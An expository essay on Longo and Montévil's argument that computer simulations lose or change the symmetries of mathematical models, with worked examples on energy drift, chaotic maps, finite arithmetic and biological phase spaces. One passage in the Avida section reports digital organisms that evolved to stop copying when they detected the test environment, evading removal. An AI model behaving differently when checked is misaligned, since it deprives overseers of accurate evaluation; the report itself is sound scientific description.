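# Longo and Montévil on Mathematical Models and Computer Simulations

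## What Longo and Montévil compare

A mathematical model describes a phenomenon with mathematical structures, mostly equations over continuous quantities such as time, position or population density. A computer simulation is a program whose run represents the phenomenon. Many simulations compute approximate solutions to a model's equations, while others start from rules that a programmer writes directly as code. Philosophers of science disagree about how simulations relate to models, including whether a simulation is just a model that a computer solves.

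In *Comparing Symmetries in Models and Simulations*, a 2017 handbook chapter, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil compare the symmetries of mathematical models, the programs that implement them, and simulations that have no underlying equation. They hold that each has its own symmetries, and that the same question has different answers across the three.

Longo began in mathematical logic and the theory of computing, as a professor at Pisa, and moved in 1990 to the CNRS (the French national research organisation) and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. In 2014 Longo was working on theories of organisms, according to the biographical note in *Computations and Natural Sciences* (Longo 2014). Montévil is a theoretical biologist at a Paris institute for the history and philosophy of science. Together they wrote the book *Perspectives on Organisms* (2014), and they summarise its main ideas in *From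 Logic to Biology via Physics* (2017).

The fourteen-page chapter appears in the *Springer Handbook of Model-Based Science*, whose editors, Magnani and Bertolotti (2017), placed it with the chapters on physics, chemistry and the life sciences rather than those on computation. Its five sections cover approximation, what equations and computations do, randomness in biology, symmetries and information in physics and biology, and theoretical symmetries and randomness. In *Selected publications by Giuseppe Longo, after 1990*, Longo lists its former, more direct title, "Models vs. Simulations: a comparison by their Theoretical Symmetries". The chapter's abstract only announces the comparison, so the reasoning here comes from companion texts, chiefly the survey *From Logic to Biology via Physics* and a 2025 paper by Longo on symmetry in geometry and physics.

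### Symmetry and conservation

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a law, an equation or an object unchanged in the respect that matters. For example, rotating a circle about its centre produces the same circle. Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez (2024), in *Symmetries and Representation*, give the example of a train cabin. A passenger cannot tell from anything that happens inside it whether the train is stationary or moving smoothly at constant speed, so adding the same constant velocity to everything is a symmetry of the laws of motion. An invariant is a quantity or property that stays the same under a transformation or throughout a process, as the radius does when the circle rotates.

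Physicists use symmetries as everyday tools. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) describes a simple check based on symmetry. If a model works the same way whether time runs forward or backward, a result with odd powers of the frequency must be wrong.

The deeper use comes from a theorem that the German mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. It shows that energy stays constant if a law stays the same when one shifts the clock, and that momentum does if the law stays the same when one shifts every position by the same amount. Longo (2025), in *Symmetries and Symmetry Breaking, from Geometry to Physics, via Painting*, adds rotation, which keeps angular momentum constant, and shifts in the phase of a wave function, which keep electric charge constant. The theorem requires that the symmetry be continuous, meaning it covers shifts of every size, however small, and that the equations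 of motion come from Hamilton's principle, which derives a system's path from a single quantity called the action.

A mass on a spring shows the connection. Let the mass be m, its displacement x, its velocity v, its acceleration a and the stiffness of the spring k. The law of motion is ma = −kx and the energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Differentiating gives

dE/dt = v(ma + kx) + ½(dk/dt)x².

The law of motion makes the bracket zero. The remaining term is zero when k does not depend on time, that is, when the law is the same tomorrow as today. A spring that softens with age breaks this symmetry, and the energy falls. Similarly, momentum is conserved when the law is the same everywhere in space. A spring fixed to a wall singles out a place, so the momentum of the mass swings back and forth. When two masses are joined by a spring in empty space, the law depends only on the distance between them, and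 their total momentum never changes.

Longo and Montévil go beyond textbook physics when they hold that the conserved quantities, and hence the symmetries, make a physical object what it is. Mechanics treats a falling stone as a point of mass m throughout its fall. It ignores the stone's colour and past, and any other body of mass m could take the stone's place. Electrons are fully interchangeable. Longo and Montévil call such objects generic and their trajectories specific, because the theory singles out one optimal path. Physics, they write, defines matter only through working contrasts, such as with energy or the vacuum. Longo quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl for the general view: "All a priori statements in physics have their origin in symmetry".

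Baker, in *What Are Symmetries?*, gives Longo and Montévil some independent philosophical support by treating symmetries as part of a theory's content. A theory has a symmetry, on his account, when it includes the stipulation that models related by that symmetry represent the same possibility. This is weaker than what Longo and Montévil want, because it determines which descriptions count as the same but not what objects consist of. The weaker view may still be enough for a comparison with computers, since it implies that changing a theory's symmetries changes its content.

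The phase space of a theory or model is the set of all states it allows a system to be in. For the mass on the spring, it is a plane with position along one axis and velocity along the other, and every possible motion is a curve in that plane. Physicists fix the phase space before they compute anything, and they choose it based on the theory's observables and invariants. Longo and Montévil argue that biologists cannot do the same because evolution keeps changing the phase space.

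### Three frames, one question

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined one thing as a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about the other. *Agent based modelling*, an introductory web page, starts from this definition. Foxes and rabbits are a convenient test case because ecologists study them in all three of the chapter's frames.

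**The mathematical model.** Let x be the density of rabbits and y that of foxes. The classic predator–prey equations are

dx/dt = x(α − βy),  dy/dt = y(δx − γ),

where the four Greek letters are positive constants for birth, predation and death. Along every solution the quantity V = δx − γ ln x + βy − α ln y keeps its value, which one can check by differentiating. It follows that, away from a steady balance, both populations go round a closed cycle for ever and neither reaches zero. An equation of this sort answers questions about all starting points at once, and gives the reason. Can the foxes die out? In this model they cannot.

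**The implementation.** A computer cannot follow x and y through continuous time, so the programmer divides time into finite steps of length h. This is called discretisation. In the simplest method, the density of rabbits after each step is x + hx(α − βy), and the density of foxes is updated in a similar way. The computer then rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. The running program is a discrete-state machine, Alan Turing's term for a machine that jumps between separate, exactly identifiable states.

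This frame is the one to use for numerical predictions, such as how many foxes there will be after ten years, given these starting densities, and with what error. But V is no longer constant. With all four constants at 1, a step of 0.1, two units of rabbits and one of foxes, a single step takes V from 2.307 to 2.312. And if the density of foxes ever exceeds 11, the next step gives a negative density of rabbits, which the equations rule out. A smaller step or a better method corrects these errors well enough for practical purposes. Still, when a population vanishes in such a run, the step length may be the cause, and the user has to check whether it is.

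The **purely computational approach** uses no equations. Each animal is an agent, a small bundle of data and rules. A fox, for example, moves to a neighbouring square, eats a rabbit if one is there, breeds with a certain probability, and dies after a set number of turns without food. In an object-oriented programming language, the programmer defines a class "fox" once, with its attributes and possible actions, and the program creates as many foxes from it as the run requires. The modeller then asks what pattern follows from these rules. Because foxes now come in whole numbers, the last one can starve, and this time extinction is a proper result of the rules.

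Other philosophers make similar distinctions. Nersessian and Macleod (2017), in *Models and simulations*, another chapter of the same handbook, distinguish simulation within a well-developed theory, usually a physical one, from simulation without an overarching theory, and they count agent-based work as the latter. Boyer-Kassem (2014), in *Layers of Models in Computer Simulations*, discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a computer simulates an object when it solves a computational model that represents the object. Boyer-Kassem finds this scheme too simple for at least one modern case in physics. The scheme still places a computational model between the equation and the machine's output, which is where Longo and Montévil look for a change of symmetry.

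### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning is as follows.

1. A theory defines its objects by the symmetries it assumes and the invariants that go with them.
2. Moving a model of continuous quantities onto a discrete-state machine removes some of these symmetries and adds others.
3. Therefore the simulation is a different theoretical object from the model, and the two can give different answers about the same phenomenon.

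The claim about machines is the easiest to test. The predator–prey equations stay the same when the clock is shifted by any amount, but a program with a time step of 0.1 stays the same only when the shift is a whole number of steps. Noether's theorem requires symmetry under shifts of every size, so in its usual form it guarantees nothing for the program. With simple numerical methods, the energy of a simulated physical system does drift.

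Rounding breaks a more elementary symmetry. Real numbers have the same sum however they are grouped, but in the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Jebeile and a colleague (2021) point out a practical consequence of discretisation, which is that numerical methods introduce their own instability. This is separate from sensitivity to initial conditions (the rapid growth of tiny differences in the starting state) and from sensitivity to the structure of the model.

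The machine also gains the ability to repeat a run exactly. No physical measurement picks out a single point, so a classical physicist always works with a small range of starting states that the instruments cannot tell apart. Longo and Montévil attribute the randomness of chaotic systems to this range and to the exponential divergence of trajectories that start within it. The machine's state, by contrast, is an exact string of digits, so restarting from the same string with the same order of operations reproduces the same run. They consider this "identical iteration" typical of the virtual image.

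The chapter's last section extends the same line of thought to randomness. In the survey, Longo and Montévil claim that in all existing physical theories a random event comes with a change of symmetry. For example, the six faces of a die are equivalent possibilities until a throw makes one of them the result. Physicists call such a change symmetry breaking.

Outcomes with unequal probabilities also have a symmetry. If outcome A has probability p and outcome B has probability 1 − p, a bet that pays 1/p when A occurs has the same expected value, 1, as a bet that pays 1/(1 − p) when B occurs. Experimenters test this symmetry when they check a probability. Longo and Montévil compare the status of the general claim to that of Church's thesis, the accepted but unprovable claim that a formal system of computation can calculate exactly what one can calculate by a fixed procedure. They acknowledge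 that thermodynamics is an awkward case, because the broken symmetry there is between past and future, and no single random event breaks it.

In an ordinary sequential program, each state has one successor rather than a set of equivalent next states. The "chance" by which a simulated rabbit breeds usually comes from a formula applied to a stored starting number. But for programs made of several processes running side by side, the theory gives a finite list of possible paths and attaches no probabilities to them.

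The strength of the conclusion depends on how one reads the premise about objects. If symmetries are only part of a theory's content, as Baker holds, then a model and its implementation differ in content, which few numerical analysts would dispute. Longo and Montévil mean something stronger, that a program which loses the conservation of energy no longer deals with quite the same pendulum or planet. This requires their view that symmetries constitute the objects of physics. The purely computational approach needs separate treatment because it doesn't start from an equation. There are then no symmetries for the machine to remove, and one has to compare the program's rules and possible states directly with a theory of the phenomenon.

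Longo and Montévil open the abstract of *Comparing Symmetries in Models and Simulations* by crediting computer simulations with "remarkable novelties in knowledge construction", so their comparison is not an attack on simulation. In *Computer modelling and natural phenomena*, Longo (2003) had already asked computer scientists to recognise both the expressiveness of digital computing and its internal limits, as a step towards better relations with the sciences that use computers as tools. The argument is about theories, so it does not require nature itself to be continuous.

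A difference in symmetry also does not show how large the error in a given result will be. In *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, Corless (2025) notes that a numerical method can produce chaos where the differential equation has none, or suppress chaos where the equation has it. Yet simulations of chaotic systems often succeed, and Corless examines several mathematical explanations of why. The statistics of long simulated runs are usually right, but no theorem yet guarantees that they should be.

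## Physical systems: oscillators, pendulums and chaotic maps

The mass on a spring is simple enough that one can work out by hand how a program affects its symmetries. In units where the mass and stiffness are both 1, the position x and velocity v obey x′ = v and v′ = −x, where the prime means a rate of change, and the energy is (x² + v²)/2. Every exact motion is a circle in the phase plane, which the state completes in 2π units of time.

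### What happens to the energy

The explicit Euler method, the simple one from the predator–prey example, computes both updates from the old values. The new position is x + hv and the new velocity is v − hx. Squaring and adding gives

(x + hv)² + (v − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²),

so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy after 100 steps is about 2.7 times too large, and the mass has only swung back and forth about one and a half times. The circle has become an outward spiral. A shorter step postpones the trouble without removing it: with h = 0.01 the same stretch of time takes 1,000 steps, and the energy ends up 10.5% too large. Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, derives the general factor, 1 + h²k/m for mass m and stiffness k, and comments "Not good."

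The repair is cheap. Update the velocity first, then use the new velocity to update the position. Writing X and V for the new values, V = v − hx and X = x + hV. This method conserves the quantity x² + v² − hxv exactly, because

X² + V² − hXV = X(X − hV) + V² = Xx + V² = x² + V(hx + V) = x² + Vv = x² + v² − hxv.

Starting from x = 1 and v = 0 with h = 0.1, the energy now stays within about 5% of its true value however long the run, rounding aside. (Roussel updates the position first, which flips the sign of the last term.)

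The improvement comes from preserving area in the phase plane. Under the exact motion, a patch of starting states keeps its area as it moves. Vesely (2005), in *Symplectic Algorithms*, notes that the explicit Euler method increases this area by the same factor as the energy, whereas the velocity-first method preserves it. Mathematicians call a method symplectic when it preserves this area or, in systems with more variables, the corresponding sum of areas. A symplectic method conserves an energy slightly different from the true one. For the oscillator, that energy is the short expression above, but for most systems it is an infinite series in the step length.

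Numerical analysts can choose a structure and build a method that preserves it, so discretisation does not by itself determine which structure is lost. *Lie groups and continuum mechanics* (de Saxcé and Razafindralandy, 2023) even describes how to construct methods from the whole symmetry group of a mechanical problem's equations.

Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden found a limit to this in *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988). In general, a fixed-step method that preserves both the symplectic structure and the exact energy must follow the exact trajectories, with at most the timing wrong. *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) sketches why. A symplectic method follows the motion given by its own energy function. If it also conserves the true energy, and the system has no other conserved quantities, its energy function must be a function of the true one, which gives the same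 curves.

For the oscillator, a method can preserve both area and energy, which illustrates the theorem. It does so if each update uses the average of the old and new values of x and v. Each step then moves the state along exactly the right circle, but through an angle of 2 arctan(h/2), which is 0.09992 instead of 0.1. The computed motion is therefore correct except that it runs slow by about three seconds an hour. *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators* proves that something similar holds for any system with one position and one momentum. But nobody has a formula for the trajectories of a double pendulum, so there the programmer has to give up preserving area or energy exactly. Which matters more is "probably very problem dependent", according to *Explicit invariant-preserving integration of differential equations using homogeneous projection* (2025).

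*Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017) describes a method that varies the step length to give the correct energy, but it preserves a different structure, which includes time and energy among the variables. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* argues that the theorem also applies to variable steps, since one can rewrite such a method as a fixed-step method in the larger space that includes time and energy.

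All this supports a moderate version of Longo and Montévil's premise about machines. A program usually does lose some of the model's structure. But the velocity-first program exactly describes a slightly different oscillator, and the difference shrinks in proportion to h. That oscillator can be called a different theoretical object, though a very similar one. *Non-unique Hamiltonians for Discrete Symplectic Dynamics* (2024) proves that infinitely many energy functions fit any symplectic run of the oscillator. This can happen because the continuous motion could have gone round the circle an extra time between two steps. If invariants define the object, then the run alone does not determine which continuous object it represents, which favours Longo and Montévil.

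### Starting the pendulum twice

Better methods reduce energy drift. Longo's other argument concerns exact repetition, which programs do perfectly. Longo's *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002) uses the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. If someone starts the pendulum and a simulation of it on the values 3 and 7, lets them run, and then starts both again on the same values, the program retraces its first trajectory, rounding errors included. The pendulum can only be launched somewhere in a small interval around 3 and 7, so after long enough it departs from its first trajectory, perhaps greatly.

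On the first run, the pendulum and the program will generally move differently, but neither looks more realistic than the other, and Longo does not claim otherwise. Only repeating the run distinguishes them, so Longo also uses repetition to distinguish a machine from a brain. This test would show that a turbulent river is physical within moments, but would take a little longer with a double pendulum.

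A footnote in the same text gives another example. Mathematicians have found starting positions from which three, six, nineteen or even ninety-nine bodies follow one another around closed curves under gravity. A computer simulation repeats this motion exactly each time it runs, but in space the pull of a small comet ten billion kilometres away would throw the bodies off these orbits.

The equations of the double pendulum are deterministic, so they have only one solution from exactly 3 and 7, just as the program gives the same result when rerun from those values. In this respect the program matches the equations, and both differ from the physical pendulum. The equations also have a continuum of other solutions starting inside the same interval, and a mathematician can reason about all of them together, while a single run follows one starting point. The rerun is therefore a reason not to treat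 one run as a stand-in for the pendulum, but it is weaker evidence of a difference between the program and the equations.

### From ten digits to none

How long the pendulum takes to depart from its first trajectory depends on how fast small differences grow. Longo uses the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

xₙ₊₁ = k xₙ(1 − xₙ).

At k = 4, a small gap between two starting values doubles on average at each step. A gap of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore reaches order 1 in about 33 steps, since 2³³ is roughly 10¹⁰, and after that a starting value measured to ten decimal places is useless for forecasting.

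Rounding errors grow in the same way. Colonna (1993), in *The Subjectivity of Computers*, ran a rescaled version of this map, in which the population ranges from 0 to 1.33, using five algebraically equivalent formulas. On one IBM machine, all five agreed to six decimal places at step 30, but by step 60 they gave 1.04, 0.85, 0.53, 1.32 and 1.21. Extra digits delayed the errors only in proportion to their number. With 10 decimal digits, the whole-number part was first wrong at step 35, and with 100 digits at step 335.

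Colonna also ran one program for the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, on three computers. The pictures agreed until about step 4,700. Near step 4,980, one computer's results suddenly diverged from the others, and near step 5,060 the remaining two diverged from each other. All three still drew the familiar butterfly shape. In another test, Colonna compiled a single line of code for the population map on one machine with two optimisation settings, and the results were again incompatible.

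Exact repetition thus belongs to a program together with its compiler and processor, and it can fail when someone moves the program to another machine. This complicates the notion of "the same program", but the argument still holds. Once the user has fixed the hardware, the compiled code and the order of operations, the run repeats, whereas no comparable list of things to fix would make a double pendulum repeat.

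### An invariant that finite arithmetic destroys

A computed trajectory of the logistic map becomes inaccurate but remains chaotic. The result is much worse for the closely related doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles x and drops any whole-number part. The logistic map at k = 4 is the same rule in other coordinates, because if we write x = sin²(πy), each step doubles y.

In binary notation, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the leading digit. Almost every real number has an endless, non-repeating string of binary digits, so its trajectory never settles into a cycle. But any multiple of 2⁻⁵³ has at most 53 binary digits after the point, so its trajectory reaches zero within 53 steps and stays there. In exact arithmetic, a trajectory starting at one third alternates between one third and two thirds forever, but one starting at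 the nearest number that a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format reaches zero at step 54.

The exact map leaves an even distribution of points between 0 and 1 unchanged, but the computer does not preserve this invariant. If one applies the map on a machine to a large number of evenly spread points, they all end up at zero. No rounding error accumulates, because each doubling and each subtraction is exact. The collapse is due entirely to the set of numbers that the machine can store, and more digits only delay it. It is hard to find a purer example of what Longo and Montévil mean, since the implementation follows the rule exactly and still loses the behaviour the rule is famous for. Li (2004), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, drew the same lesson for this map and a few similar ones, but warned that it does not carry over directly to most chaotic systems.

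Researchers dispute how far it carries over. In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) studied the generalised Bernoulli map, x → βx mod 1, in which β can be any number above 1. They chose it because its exact long-run distribution is known. There are only about a billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, and every run on a finite set of states ends in a repeating cycle, so they could find all the cycles and work out how likely a random start was to end up in each. They used this to calculate the averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ for an infinitely large set of infinitely long runs, and compared these with the exact values.

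| Value of β | Result in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Even whole numbers | Every run collapses to zero |
| Odd whole numbers | Small errors, but about 100 times rounding error |
| 5/4 | Errors up to about 2.5% |
| 3/2 | Errors up to about 7.5% |
| 4/3 | Errors up to about 14% |

The errors at fractional values of β are the worrying ones, because a result that is 14% off does not look wrong. They seem to come from a shortage of cycles. For β = 3/2, the exact map has cycles of every length from three upwards, but the 32-bit version has only ten cycles, the longest of which takes 11,050 steps. Boghosian and colleagues concluded that higher precision would not fix the problem and that published simulations of turbulence and molecules might have it too.

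Peter Coveney then co-wrote a paper that withdrew much of this. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with several number formats. For every β from 1 up to, but not including, 2, higher precision brought the computed distribution closer to the exact one, and 64-bit results were good. The problem remained only for β = 2 and the other even whole numbers. The team also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. This stops a run from repeating the same cycle, and it made 32-bit results about as good as 64-bit ones. It did not help for β = 2, because the calculation there involves no rounding.

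Simulations of larger systems take even longer to repeat. Klöwer and colleagues simulated a standard chaotic model of atmospheric waves in low-precision 16-bit arithmetic. The longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables and almost 33 billion with nine. They extrapolate that a climate model with a million variables would never come near to repeating itself, although they add that it remains unclear how far such simulations are from the continuous equations. The broad claim of 2019 therefore looks too strong. It still holds for a handful of maps, for which no finite precision is enough, and as a warning about low precision in systems with few variables.

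In *When integers embrace the beauty of complex numbers*, Alcover-Garau and Nepomuceno (2026) argue that if nature itself is discrete, finite arithmetic may describe it more faithfully than the continuum, which would then be the approximation. But in their own runs of the logistic map, the result depends on the number of binary places used. With a start of 1/8 and k = 3.375, three places lead to a cycle of two values, four to a single fixed value, and five or six to longer cycles. Interpreting any of these results as physics would require an independent reason to believe that nature works to that number of places.

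### Shadows, ensembles and proofs

Most people who simulate chaotic systems accept that the computed trajectory is not the exact one from the chosen starting point. A common defence of these simulations is shadowing. For certain well-behaved chaotic maps, mathematicians have proved that some exact trajectory, from a slightly different starting point, stays close to the computed one for ever. The computed trajectory is then an accurate picture of one that the model allows.

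Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, points out that this defence has a gap because the exact trajectory need not be typical. In the doubling map, for example, the computed fall to zero is an exact trajectory, but a very untypical one. Lanford also tested the logistic map at k = 4, in different coordinates, from 1,000 random starting points in 64-bit arithmetic, and 890 of them got stuck at a single point. For another chaotic map, however, the main computed cycle, 27.6 million steps long, matched the exact distribution so well that the two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph. Colonna makes the more practical objection that shadowing changes the starting point, so it doesn't help someone who wants a forecast from a given one.

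Another reply is to run the program many times from slightly different starting values and study the averages. In conference slides, Coveney (2019) recommends "extensive ensemble and time averaging". This is a good answer to the objection that a rerun repeats exactly. The spread of starting values corresponds to the interval in which the experimenter launches the pendulum, and the runs separate as real pendulums would. If a random-number generator produces the spread, restarting it from the same seed reproduces the whole ensemble, but the averages are meant to be reproducible anyway. However, ensembles do not remove the errors caused by finite arithmetic, since the 14% error was that of a perfect, infinite ensemble.

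*On the periodic solutions of the three-body problem* describes "clean numerical simulation", a method for computing a reliable chaotic trajectory over any finite stretch of time. It combines very accurate steps with a large number of digits and checks the result against a second run with even less numerical noise. Longer trajectories require more digits, about three more for every ten steps of the logistic map at k = 4.

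In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and always rounds them outwards, which guarantees that the true value lies between them. In a chaotic system the bounds move apart quickly, and for the logistic map at k = 4 in 64-bit arithmetic they would be too far apart to be useful within about 50 steps. Over short pieces of motion, they stay close enough to use in proofs. Around 2000, Warwick Tucker used them to prove that the Lorenz equations have the chaotic attractor that simulations had long shown.

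A computer can also check each step of a mathematical proof about a continuous equation, without simulating the equation. Some questions call for a proof, such as whether an equation of fluid flow ever produces an infinite speed. A simulation with finite steps cannot settle this, because a very large computed speed may be a true infinity, a large finite value or an error caused by the method.

A machine that checks such a proof is still a discrete-state machine, but it manipulates the symbols of an argument about real numbers and does not replace continuous time or space with a grid. Exact repetition is an advantage here, since anyone can rerun the check and should get the same result. The limits that Longo and Montévil describe are therefore limits on simulation, and they do not stop a computer from establishing exact facts about a continuous model. Such a proof does not show that the model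 describes the physical system correctly.

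## Biological systems: possibilities fixed in advance

A theorist can describe in advance every possible state of the oscillator, the double pendulum and the logistic map. Longo and Montévil think that this is true of all physical systems, even when events are random, but not of biological ones. If they are right, simulating a living thing is difficult even before any discretisation or rounding, because nobody can specify the set of states the program should work on.

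### Random events in physics

Longo and Montévil call an event random when knowledge of a system at one time is not enough to deduce what happens to it next. The theory still gives the complete list of possible outcomes, and usually their probabilities. Longo and Montévil also claim that every random event breaks a symmetry, a claim they compare to Church's thesis. They base it on examining individual cases, the simplest of which is the die.

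In quantum mechanics, a measurement picks out certain directions in the space of possible states. Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with its spin pointing east. A half turn about the east–west axis leaves this state unchanged but swaps up and down, so a vertical measurement is equally likely to find the spin up or down. If the result is up, the same half turn would change the new state, so the measurement has broken the symmetry.

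A critical transition is a change of state, such as the onset of magnetism, at which parts of a material become correlated over all distances. Iron above about 770 °C has no overall magnetic direction. As it cools past that point, tiny fluctuations determine the direction of its magnetism, though the physical laws are the same for every direction.

In chaotic dynamics, the equivalent possibilities are starting states too close to tell apart. When the symmetry breaks, only the observer's knowledge changes, so Longo and Montévil call this randomness epistemic. Quantum measurement, by contrast, changes the object itself.

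Longo and Montévil's one case from outside physics is a set of programs running side by side. If two of them request the same printer at once, programmers say they "do not care" which prints first, since the system has to work either way. Once the system has taken one path, it cannot go back and take the other.

The outcomes are symmetric in a strict sense for the electron and the iron, where one can write down the transformation that swaps them. For the programs, the outcomes are symmetric only in that each is possible. In this loose sense the claim is nearly true by definition, because an event with only one possible outcome would not be random. The argument about biology needs only the weaker claim that the list of possible outcomes exists before the event.

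### When the list itself changes

Cooling iron is the closest physics comes to what Longo and Montévil see in organisms. Below the critical temperature, physicists need a new quantity, the magnetisation, which is zero above that temperature. But the theory already includes the atoms whose alignment the magnetisation measures, and every direction the magnetisation could take. Longo and Montévil argue that in biology, chance affects the observables themselves, the quantities a theory has to describe.

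In 2012 Longo, Montévil and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman illustrated this with the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps many fish at their depth. It evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once it existed, the amount of gas in it mattered to the animal's survival, and it gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. Longo and Montévil call this relation enablement, meaning that a trait makes other traits possible without causing them the way a force causes an acceleration. They doubt that anyone could have listed in advance what swim bladders would make possible.

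Longo and Montévil treat biological objects as specific and their trajectories as generic, the reverse of their account of physics. Two mice differ in ways that can alter an experiment, and the word "mouse" refers to common descent rather than to identical behaviour. An evolutionary path is one of many possible paths and optimises nothing. A falling stone never takes the wrong path, whereas most species have died out and almost half of mammalian fertilisations do not lead to a birth.

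Biologists do find regularities. They often take oxygen consumption in mammals to grow as body mass to the power ¾, and the duration of rhythms such as the heartbeat as mass to the power ¼. A mammal 10,000 times heavier than another should then use 1,000 times as much oxygen, and its heart should beat a tenth as often. If this held everywhere, it would be a symmetry under changes of scale. Longo and Montévil reviewed the literature and found that some groups of animals follow other trends. They call such regularities constraints, which hold for a time and within limits.

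Their positive proposal is more tentative. In *From physics to biology by extending criticality and symmetry breakings*, Longo and Montévil (2011) suggest that an organism stays in a critical state over a whole range of temperatures, pressures and times, changing its symmetries as it goes, whereas iron is critical at only one temperature. This "extended criticality" needs new tools because the standard mathematics of critical transitions depends on a single critical point. Longo has since written that biological knowledge rests on "non-conservation principles", the first being Darwin's descent with modification. Longo (2020) wants to place the uniform dynamics of physics inside a "heterogenesis", which would be better suited to historical sciences. These outlines of a theory do not yet yield predictions that an experimenter could check against a rival theory's.

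One objection is that a fish consists of atoms, whose positions and velocities form a phase space that physicists can fix in advance, and that every future swim bladder is somewhere in it. Likewise, one can define the set of all DNA sequences of a given length, though it is too large to list. Longo and Montévil answer that the phase space relevant to biology consists of functions, traits and organisms. They add that reduction is a relation between theories, and that anyone who thinks physics already contains the biological concepts would have to show this by deriving them.

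That answer is reasonable, but it limits the claim. The atoms may well have a fixed phase space, but biologists lack a list of the features that will matter. Over a few generations, they often have such a list. Population geneticists, for example, successfully use a fixed phase space to follow the frequencies of two known variants of a gene. The argument applies to longer stretches of evolution, in which new functions appear.

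### Ten traits and an eleventh

In *Comparing Symmetries in Models and Simulations*, Longo and Montévil use the distinctive features of agent-based and object-oriented languages to discuss the role of phase spaces in physics and biology. These languages make a good test because a program can create new objects as it runs. The predator–prey equations always have two variables, whereas an agent-based program creates a new fox object at each birth.

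A simulated population of 100 foxes with ten yes/no traits each has 1,000 yes/no values, and so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. No computer could visit them all, but one sentence is enough to describe the whole set. This is still true when foxes are born. Each new fox multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and the description becomes "any number of foxes, with ten yes/no traits each".

Such a model also has symmetries. Banisch (2014), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models*, treats a run as a random walk on a graph, a network whose points are the states of the whole population, and studies the graph's symmetry group. If the rules treat all foxes alike, the foxes are interchangeable, like electrons, and it is enough to count how many there are of each of the 1,024 types. This reduces the number of states from 10³⁰¹ to about 10¹⁴⁵. A program can give each fox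 a record of its past, but only in a form the programmer has provided. By Longo and Montévil's standard, then, the animals in the usual agent-based model are generic objects, like those of physics.

No run produces an eleventh trait unless the rules provide for one. If the programmer adds it by hand, the number of states rises to 2¹¹⁰⁰. Some languages, such as Python, let a running program add new attributes to its objects, so a rule could add traits at random. But a new attribute called "digs burrows" has no effect until some other rule uses it. For new traits to have an effect, the program also has to generate new rules, and researchers in artificial evolution have been building such programs for decades.

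### Evolving programs

Avida, a system from the 1990s, holds a population of small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain logical operations get more processing time and so copy themselves faster. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it for *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Their ancestor program had 50 instructions, drawn from a set of 26. There are about 6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of that length, and the copies could also grow longer. The hardest rewarded operation compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded only that operation.

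The operation was on the researchers' list of rewards, so a defender of Longo and Montévil can say that the researchers fixed the target in advance. That defense is harder to make in another case. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to remove mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents by testing each mutant in a separate environment. Programs soon evolved that escaped removal by not copying when they received the inputs typical of the test, a trait that nobody had listed in advance.

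This is a serious problem for the simple version of the argument. Avida has a fixed phase space, made up of its instructions and the possible contents of its memory, but that is comparable to the atoms of a fish rather than to its organs. The programmers had no complete list of possible behaviours. The program and the fish both have possibilities fixed in advance if the low-level description counts, and neither does if only functions and traits count. The eleventh-trait example works against models whose programmer writes the traits in directly, such as the 100 foxes, but not against models in which traits arise from instructions.

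Avida still differs from biological systems in two ways. The first is that its rules and stored starting values determine everything that happens in it, including the unforeseen behaviour, so a rerun produces the same results. Nobody has derived organs from physics in a comparable way, and Longo and Montévil doubt that existing physics would make this possible. The second difference is how long new functions keep appearing. The Avida researchers chose the world and the rewards, whereas organisms continually change the conditions under which they and others survive.

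Newer work loosens the second restriction. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another inside a shared memory. A language model generates the variations, and each new program has to beat all the earlier winners, so the standard of success changes from round to round. The programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not evolved against. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as if approaching one all-purpose strategy.

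A moving target can therefore produce general skill without producing an ever-wider range of functions. This result fits Longo and Montévil's picture of artificial evolution, but it cannot show that artificial evolution is limited in principle. The convergence may be specific to this one small game, and natural evolution also converges, as when sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes.

### A whole cell in a computer

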